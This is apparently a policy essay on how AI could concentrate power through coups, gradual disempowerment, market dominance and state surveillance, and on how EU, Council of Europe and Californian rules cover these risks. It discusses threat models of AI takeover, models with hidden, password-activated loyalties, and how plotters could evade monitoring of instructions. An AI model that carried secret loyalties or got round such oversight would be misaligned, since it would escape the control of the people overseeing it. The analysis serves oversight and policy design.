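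A stranger objection came up in the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*. If a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover would destroy nearly all of it, a coup that prevented an AI takeover would be an improvement whenever the chance of an AI takeover was above 10%. One reply was that a plotter has to trust the AI, because most of the people who could supervise it would oppose the coup. That makes it easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself. If the AI hands power to the plotter anyway, this suggests that alignment was going well and an AI takeover was already unlikely. The coup would then mostly have replaced futures in which nobody took over. This is a good answer, but particular safeguards against coups could still increase the risk from AI.

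Another commenter worried that leaders would use the danger as an excuse to put their own allies in charge of AI companies. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend some measures that one leader can't remove alone, such as technically enforced terms of use. They concede that a powerful leader could dismantle many of their other recommended measures on the way to a coup.

### Influence that people lose gradually

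*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without a coup or a rebellion by AI. It first argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today for two reasons. One is that people steer them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy. The other is more important but easy to overlook because it has always been present. These systems need human work and thought to function, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

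About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Companies serve ordinary people largely because those people have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work and labour's share fell to 10%, companies would have much less reason to serve them. The change could speed itself up, because employers and students who expect AI to take over a job stop investing in the skills the job requires.

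States depend on their citizens for taxes and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which lives off oil or similar income and so has less need to listen to its people. This comparison is the closest their argument comes to historical evidence. They also expect competition to lead to AI replacing police and soldiers who might refuse orders. The same loss makes a coup easier, though in that case a leader plans it.

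Culture has been limited by the need for living people to hold beliefs, so an ideology that destroys its followers usually disappears with them. AI systems that write, share and select ideas could keep an ideology going even if it was disastrous for people.

Using one system to correct another can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People can then buy what they need, but they depend on payments from a government that no longer relies on their taxes. Companies can also spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising that favour further automation.

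Aligning each AI system with its owner isn't enough in this scenario, because every system may already do exactly what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions, and requiring human oversight of critical ones. They regard limits on AI mainly as stopgaps, since companies will try harder to evade a rule the more profit they lose by following it, and countries that hold back will fall behind others. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

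Tom Davidson, who also writes about coups, doubts that gradual disempowerment is a separate risk. Davidson argues in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that the convincing versions either need misaligned AI or leave a few people in charge. If nobody earns wages, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. The few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies would see the danger if they had truthful AI advisers, and could coordinate to avoid it. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. Davidson adds that letting aligned AI make decisions could be good for people, and that a gradual process leaves time to respond.

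However, legal owners may not keep real control. The British tax authority still collects money in the king's name, though the king no longer decides how to spend it. But kings lost their powers largely through civil wars and revolutions, so the example also suggests that elites would notice and fight back. Davidson's objection is strong against the claim that everybody loses power, but it gives people outside the elite much less reassurance.

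Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include only feedback that makes things worse, and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, when strikes, protests and political conflict could slow or reverse the process. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes and protests, but mainly to explain why AI would weaken them, so the criticism is partly fair. Jedlička also warns that conflict over the expected arrival of powerful AI could itself be the most serious disruption.

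Gradual disempowerment easily passes the one-agent test, because organisations that keep people in charge lose out to competitors that don't. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk "systemic" in their subtitle, but it doesn't fit the financial definition, since nothing has to break down and GDP may grow throughout. The risk could meet all three conditions in Article 3(65), but each provider would see only its own small contribution. The Safety Report's 2026 definition fits best because it refers to widespread deployment across society.

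### Why concentrated power has no single category

Most of these definitions sort risks by how the harm begins or spreads, but concentrated power is an outcome that can arise in several ways. A company can win a market lawfully, a leader can plan a coup, or competition can strip most people of influence while a small elite keeps it. Davidson argues that the last of these, which is gradual, could end much like a coup even though no one set out to take power.

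A scheme can therefore cover one form of power concentration and omit another. The Safety Report dropped its chapter on market concentration in 2026, but its definition of malicious use still covers at least some coups. Google DeepMind's paper warned about individuals who gain power through AI and about entrenched dictatorships, but did not list monopolies. The European Commission's proposed competition tool covered only markets. A reader who asked only whether each document dealt with "power concentration" could answer yes for all three and miss these differences.

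### Whether overlap does any harm

Choosing a single category for each case may not matter, because categories can overlap. Clarke and Whittlestone say in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that their structural categories overlap with accidents and misuse. On this view, a coup can count as both misuse and a structural risk.

The shared model's outage can usefully be treated as both a malfunction and a systemic risk. Treating it as a malfunction leads to better testing, and treating it as a systemic risk leads to backup suppliers, which a hospital can arrange without waiting for the developer to improve its tests.

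The coup is harder to address, because the usual remedy for misuse is to restrict access and the leader already has it. Governments and armies have to adopt the measures against its preconditions, such as requiring several people to approve the use of force. A scheme like Google DeepMind's, which covers misuse but sets structural risks aside, would cover the leader's attempt but leave the conditions for its success to somebody else. Rohin Shah remarked, in the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, that "structural" suggests nobody in particular was in the wrong. Calling the coup structural could therefore lead to the opposite mistake, letting the leader who planned it blame the arms race.

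Overlap is harmless when a case on two lists gets both sets of remedies, but it does harm when the people who keep each list assume the other list covers the case, or when only one list imposes duties.

Another option is to describe each risk by several features instead of assigning it to a category. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses seven, including whether anyone intends the harm and how many agents take part. It rates gradual loss of control as unintentional and "multi-agent", which distinguishes it from a planned coup. But it rates the same risk as "variable" on at least three features, which leaves part of the description open. It also doesn't specify who has to act, and a law would need to do that for each form of concentrated power.

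## Other rules on concentrated power, and whether it belongs under systemic risk

When the Code of Practice's drafters shortened their compulsory list, they said other laws could deal better with some of the risks they had removed. If that were true of concentrated power, the systemic-risk rules' weak coverage of it would matter much less. Competition law covers much of corporate dominance, but the limits on state power have more gaps, and hardly any rule covers a takeover by a company's own leaders.

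### Markets that rivals can still enter

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates "gatekeepers", very large companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. Its two aims are contestability and fairness. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) defines a contestable market as one where other companies can overcome barriers to entry and challenge the gatekeeper on the merits of their products. Fairness concerns the terms a gatekeeper imposes on businesses that depend on it.

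A company with 80% of a market can comply with the DMA if its customers are free to leave and rivals can reach those customers. This suits a concern about lasting power, since a lead that competitors can keep challenging is less dangerous than one protected by the difficulty of switching. But the DMA doesn't address the political influence a company may buy while it leads.

By April 2026 the European Commission had designated seven gatekeepers with 23 services, including app stores, browsers, search engines and social networks, but no cloud services or chatbots. General-purpose AI models are not on the DMA's list of regulated services, so the law applies to AI only indirectly, in two ways. AI built into a designated service, such as a search engine, must follow the rules for that service. An AI product may also count as a type of service already on the list, and the Commission is considering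 whether some are "virtual assistants". A company that sells its model directly to banks might not be covered either way, even if the banks came to depend on it.

The Digital Markets Act covers cloud computing, but until recently no cloud provider had met its test for gatekeepers. The usual thresholds combine turnover or market value with at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). Cloud companies sell mostly through contracts with other companies, which makes individual users hard to count. The Commission therefore opened investigations in November 2025 and looked at lock-in, switching costs and market position instead. On 8 December 2026 it designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as the first gatekeepers for cloud computing (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's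 cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

The cloud cases show that the Commission can assess how easily customers could switch, a test that the AI Act's Annex XIII lacks. They also show how AI can deepen customers' long-standing dependence on cloud providers. The Commission's June press release, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), describes the two companies' AI tools and partnerships as "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". A hospital might choose a cloud provider for its AI model, move its patient records there, and find three years later that a better model elsewhere isn't worth the cost of moving everything again.

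Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply with the DMA, which requires them to let customers switch between software services on their clouds and continuously export their data. According to Kirkwood, few of the DMA's other duties were written with cloud computing in mind, and a separate investigation into whether the law suits the sector is still open. Data portability alone may not enable the hospital to leave its provider, because it also needs people who can rebuild its software.

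The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, criticised the Commission's conclusion in April that the DMA needed no revision. The Institute argued that the DMA's current design severely limits what the law can do about cloud and AI. The December designations weaken this criticism for cloud services but not for AI models.

### How fast competition law can act

Ordinary competition law has no list of services, so it can apply to any AI company that abuses a dominant position. In a recent case, Meta changed WhatsApp's terms in a way that shut out rival AI assistants and left only its own. It later offered to let rivals back for a fee, which the Commission considered too high for them to sustain. On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access for up to three years while the investigation continues (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for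 rival AI chatbots*). If Meta disobeys, it could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue.

The order came six months after the investigation opened, which is fast for an antitrust case. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, explained the speed in The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026), saying that competition in such markets "can be lost long before a final decision is adopted".

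Meta said it would appeal, and complained that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies would now use a paid product for free. The complaint is self-interested, but it illustrates a limit of the remedy. Competition law can greatly benefit customers by keeping five giant AI companies from becoming one, but it doesn't make any of the five accountable to the public. The order also rested on a suspected abuse, so it sets no precedent for dominance that a company wins lawfully. The abandoned New Competition Tool would have filled that gap.

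Merger control partly fills this gap, since the Commission can block a dominant company from buying its challengers. The DMA supports it by requiring gatekeepers to disclose planned acquisitions. Neither law, though, covers a government that watches its citizens or an executive who plans a coup.

### What governments may not do with AI

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some practices outright, which is stronger than a duty to reduce a risk. INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices* lists eight original prohibitions, including social scoring, real-time biometric surveillance and predictive policing that relies only on profiling. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the bans cover using a system as well as selling it. They therefore apply directly to a police force, whereas Article 55 applies only to the company that made the model.

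Social scoring means rating people over time by their behaviour or personal traits. The ban applies if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. For example, a city may not move a family down its housing list because software rated their friends and online posts as unreliable. The ban also covers companies.

The rule on live facial recognition has more exceptions. Police may use the technology in public places only when strictly necessary for one of a few purposes. *Article 5 Prohibited AI practices* lists these purposes, which include preventing a foreseeable terrorist threat and finding a suspect in a listed crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A court or independent authority must normally approve the use beforehand.

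So an interior ministry can't lawfully identify everyone at a peaceful protest as they march past. The Act treats searching the recordings afterwards as high-risk and forbids untargeted searches, but the police may search them if there is a link to a criminal offence. A government that has made unauthorised protest a crime can use the protest itself as that link. Article 5 also doesn't stop a ministry from using a language model to read messages it has lawfully obtained and work out who organised the march. The national security exclusion applies to Article 5, as it does to the rest of the Act.

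The EU's treaty powers may explain why these bans take this form. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, three of the restrictions on law enforcement rest on the EU's power over data protection, and everything else in Article 5 rests on its power over the internal market. The EU has no general power to decide how a member state divides authority between its ministers, courts and police. It can regulate surveillance as a use of personal data, but a plan to replace judges' clerks who resist orders with software that follows them is harder to describe that way.

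### A treaty that mentions the separation of powers

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a treaty that comes much closer to addressing concentrated power. Article 5 of its Framework Convention on AI requires each party to adopt measures that seek to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, and it expressly mentions the separation of powers, judicial independence and access to justice. Suppose a president gives the courts a case-management system that quietly puts lawsuits against the government at the back of the queue. Most of the AI rules discussed so far would struggle to cover this, because the system works as ordered and nobody gets hurt, but it is exactly the kind of use that Article 5 is about.

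The convention's duty is too weak. Parties must adopt measures that "seek to ensure" a result, but they do not have to achieve it. Because the convention binds states, the government most likely to abuse AI is also responsible for preventing that abuse. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, although these activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention excludes national defence entirely, so it does not cover the replacement of soldiers with AI, which is the most worrying precondition of a coup.

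The convention covers companies only indirectly. Each party must apply it to public authorities and to contractors acting for them. Each party can choose how to address risks from other private actors, but must declare its choice. The EU made its declaration when it ratified the convention, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

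As of the summer of 2026, the treaty appears not to bind anyone yet. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May, and Albania's signature on 15 June brought the number of signatories to 21. All the G7 countries have signed, but only the EU has ratified. The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU isn't a member state, so at least three of the remaining four must come from countries that are. The treaty enters into force about three months after these conditions are met.

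### California's catastrophes

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the first US law on the safety of the most advanced models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that it covers about five to eight companies. The threshold is 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's figure, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law also creates a system for reporting safety incidents and extends protection for whistleblowers, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

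All of this depends on the definition of "catastrophic risk" in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). To meet it, a model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the harm must also come from a single incident in which the model gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

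Overcharging every bank in the state by a total of $3 billion doesn't meet the definition, because high prices are neither property damage nor a single incident. Government surveillance doesn't injure anyone in the required sense, and the definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

A bloodless takeover by a company's executives fails the casualty test. One that killed 60 people would pass, but if the executives had directed the model throughout and it had obeyed, it would not have acted without human oversight or evaded anyone's control. The takeover would then meet the definition only if the model had also helped with something like a biological weapon.

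This is unfortunate, because the rest of the law suits the problem well. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which is where a takeover by insiders would begin. An employee who saw a takeover coming could also use the whistleblower rules if the definition covered it. For now, the employee would probably have to rely on California's general protection for people who report illegal acts.

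| Rule | Dominance by a company | State power over citizens | Takeover by insiders | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act | Partly, for listed services | No | No | Yes |
| EU competition law | Partly, mainly through abuse and merger cases | No | No | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 5 | No | A few practices | No | Yes |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 5 | Barely | Yes, outside defence and much of national security | Only within government | Not by June 2026 |
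| Senate Bill 53 | No | No | Only if it causes mass harm of a listed kind | Yes |

### The Paris statement and the changes of 2026

The statement from the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists six priorities, one of which is to help innovation thrive while "avoiding market concentration". It presents this as an aim of industrial policy, alongside recovery and development, but doesn't define market concentration, describe it as a risk or recommend any action. The statement has 60 signatories, including China, the EU and the African Union Commission. Reuters reported that Britain and the United States, whose companies have the most market power, did not sign.

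The document is still politically useful because it shows that dozens of governments were willing to put the words in writing five months before they appeared in the Code. It reaches the first grade on the yardstick, naming, but only for corporate power concentration.

The EU had a chance to go further when it amended the AI Act in July 2026. The amendment added to Article 5's list of banned practices, with effect from 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The additions cover apps that produce fake nude images and systems that generate child sexual abuse material, as Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* records. These harms have an obvious victim and culprit, which is seldom true of concentrated power. Lawmakers can evidently expand Article 5 quickly to cover harms of this kind.

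### What the academic literature supports

The other laws therefore leave large gaps, but it doesn't follow that systemic-risk rules should fill them. The most direct support for using them this way comes from *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024), a review of the academic literature carried out while the Code's first draft was out for comment. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts of 1,452 documents from three databases. That left 112 to check in full, and the final review included 86.

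From those 86 documents they identified 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of it. One category, "Power", is the concentration of military, economic or political power in entities that own or control AI. The definition covers all three forms, since an executive who secretly commands a model controls it without owning it. Several of the listed sources lead to this concentration, including dependence on particular providers, winner-take-all dynamics, surveillance capabilities and AI in totalitarian regimes.

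This is good evidence that scholars regard concentrated power as a large-scale risk of AI, but much weaker evidence that it meets the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Uuk and colleagues quote that definition and say they follow it, but then treat systemic risk as any large-scale threat to a society or economy. Their search terms included "structural risk", "existential risk" and "societal impact", so the review could include papers whose subject was not specific to high-impact capabilities. One of the 13 categories, harm to the environment, would be hard to fit under a strict reading of the Act.

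The paper also acknowledges that its categories come from a rapid first reading, that many of the documents had not been peer reviewed, and that the taxonomy describes what scholars discuss without judging whether it is plausible. It doesn't report how many of the 86 documents discuss power, so a reader can't tell whether the concern is widespread or limited to a handful of papers.

They write that systemic risks rarely have a single source and tend to accumulate rather than strike suddenly. They infer that providers should bear responsibility for harm to society beyond a narrow identification of risks. But the same observation can support the opposite conclusion, since a duty on one contributor among many may achieve little. The inference holds only where the provider can do or see something that nobody else can.

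### What only the developer can see

Outsiders can see some signs of concentrated power but not others. A competition authority can count a company's customers, and journalists can find out which agencies have bought surveillance software. Neither can see that a chief executive has asked engineers to make the next model favour the company's interests, or that someone has used a tenth of the firm's computing power on a project no one will explain. If a defence ministry asked a supplier for a version of its model that never refuses an order, the supplier's staff would know months before any court or parliament did.

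This seems to me the strongest reason for giving developers duties here, but it applies very unevenly. It is strong for takeovers by insiders, because nearly all the early evidence is inside the company. It is fairly strong for state power when the state buys from a leading developer. It is weak for market dominance, because customers and rivals see the problem at least as clearly as the dominant company does.

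### Tests, and who marks them

A sceptic can reply that no test of a model would reveal any of this, because the model would give the same answers whether it had ten competitors or none.

The Code doesn't limit risk assessment to testing. It also tells signatories to gather "model-independent information", which includes market analyses, forecasts and interviews with experts. The cloud investigations show that lock-in can be assessed from this sort of evidence, but the Commission needed more than a year, the help of the Dutch competition authority, and answers from customers and competitors. An AI provider can supply some of the facts about its own dominance, but it can't reach a conclusion from them because it can't require its rivals to answer questions.

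A company would also be a poor judge of its own case. Meta argued that rivals didn't need access to WhatsApp and that its fees gave them meaningful access anyway. The Commission rejected both arguments in its decision, the full text of which MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarises. Meta may still win its appeal, but few people would have wanted it to settle the question itself.

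Companies already assess their own models for cyber risk, which also involves a conflict of interest. That conflict is milder than the one in assessing concentrated power, because a company will lose customers if its model helps criminals break into banks, but it benefits when its customers can't leave. The sensible response is for the provider to report the facts and for a public authority to judge them.

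### Whether to leave it to other laws

The argument that competition law has better tools is mostly right for market dominance. Under competition law, the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover, compared with 3% for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can also order a company to open its platform, and its officials know how to define a market. The DMA doesn't list AI models, but amending it would be a more natural fix than stretching the meaning of "systemic risk".

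The argument works less well for the other two forms. Constitutional law is supposed to stop a president from ignoring the courts, and it has one great advantage over AI regulation because it applies whatever technology the president uses. But a court needs someone to bring a case and officials who will carry out the judgment. If machines that obey the president have replaced those officials, a ruling may have no effect. Constitutional courts also act on evidence of what has already happened, which could be too late in a takeover.

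Another worry is that adding compulsory categories would leave fewer people to assess each risk. Suppose a company has 52 people doing this work. Divided evenly, 13 would work on each of the Code's four specified risks, but only four would work on each of Uuk and colleagues' 13 categories if all were compulsory. The actual split would be less even, but a team of four might well miss the step that lets a novice make a pathogen. A pandemic may leave no time to respond, whereas market dominance takes years to build.

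I think this is a decisive reason not to make the whole category compulsory, but it doesn't rule out a smaller requirement. Auditors and security staff, not biologists, would check internal access logs, so the two jobs need not compete for the same experts. A seizure of power could also be as sudden as a cyberattack and much harder to undo, so leaving it off a list of acute dangers needs its own justification.

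### Duties smaller than the category

In their report on coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers guard against secret loyalties and exclusive access, and be more open about what their systems can do and how they use them. Lawmakers could turn these recommendations into fairly specific duties that would not require a company to decide whether it is too powerful.

Under a duty against secret loyalties, outside auditors would check whether a model favours particular people. They could give it 1,000 pairs of requests that differ only in whether the chief executive or a stranger benefits, and compare the answers. This test would miss a loyalty that is activated only by a password. So the company should also log every change to the model's training in a record that no single person can alter, and let the auditors read it.

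Secret loyalty is also the form of power concentration that best fits the AI Act as it stands. A model must be very capable to hide an allegiance and act on it skilfully, so the risk is plausibly specific to high-impact capabilities. If the developer sells the model to banks, ministries and software firms, the allegiance spreads down the value chain with it. If the AI Office wanted to bring part of power concentration under Article 55, it could start with secret loyalty without reading the law broadly.

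Internal use is harder to regulate under the Act. The reporting duty would require a developer to tell a regulator when it starts using a model much more capable than any it sells, what it uses the model for, and how many people have access. The third draft of the Code included a weaker version of this duty, and California already requires something similar for catastrophic risk. Companies will object that such reports reveal commercial secrets, which is a reason to keep the reports confidential. But holding them also makes the regulator a more attractive target for spies and for politicians who want to know which company is furthest ahead.

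Rules on who may command a model would work like the controls on large bank payments. Two people, one of whom doesn't report to the chief executive, would have to approve removing a model's safeguards or setting thousands of copies to work on one task. Someone independent would also read a random sample of the instructions that senior staff give. Even a small sample helps, because a takeover would need many instructions. If senior staff give 100 unlawful orders, a reviewer who reads 1% of all instructions has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one of them, and the chance rises to more than 99% with 500. The reviewer still has to recognise the order as unlawful, and plotters would try to split their plan into harmless-looking pieces.

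These controls also don't extend beyond the developer. If a defence ministry runs the model on its own computers, the developer can't see the orders it gives the model, and the AI Act gives nobody else the right to look. The developer could require a second approver as a condition of sale and build that requirement into the software. But a ministry that dislikes the condition can buy from a competitor, so the rule would have to bind every supplier.
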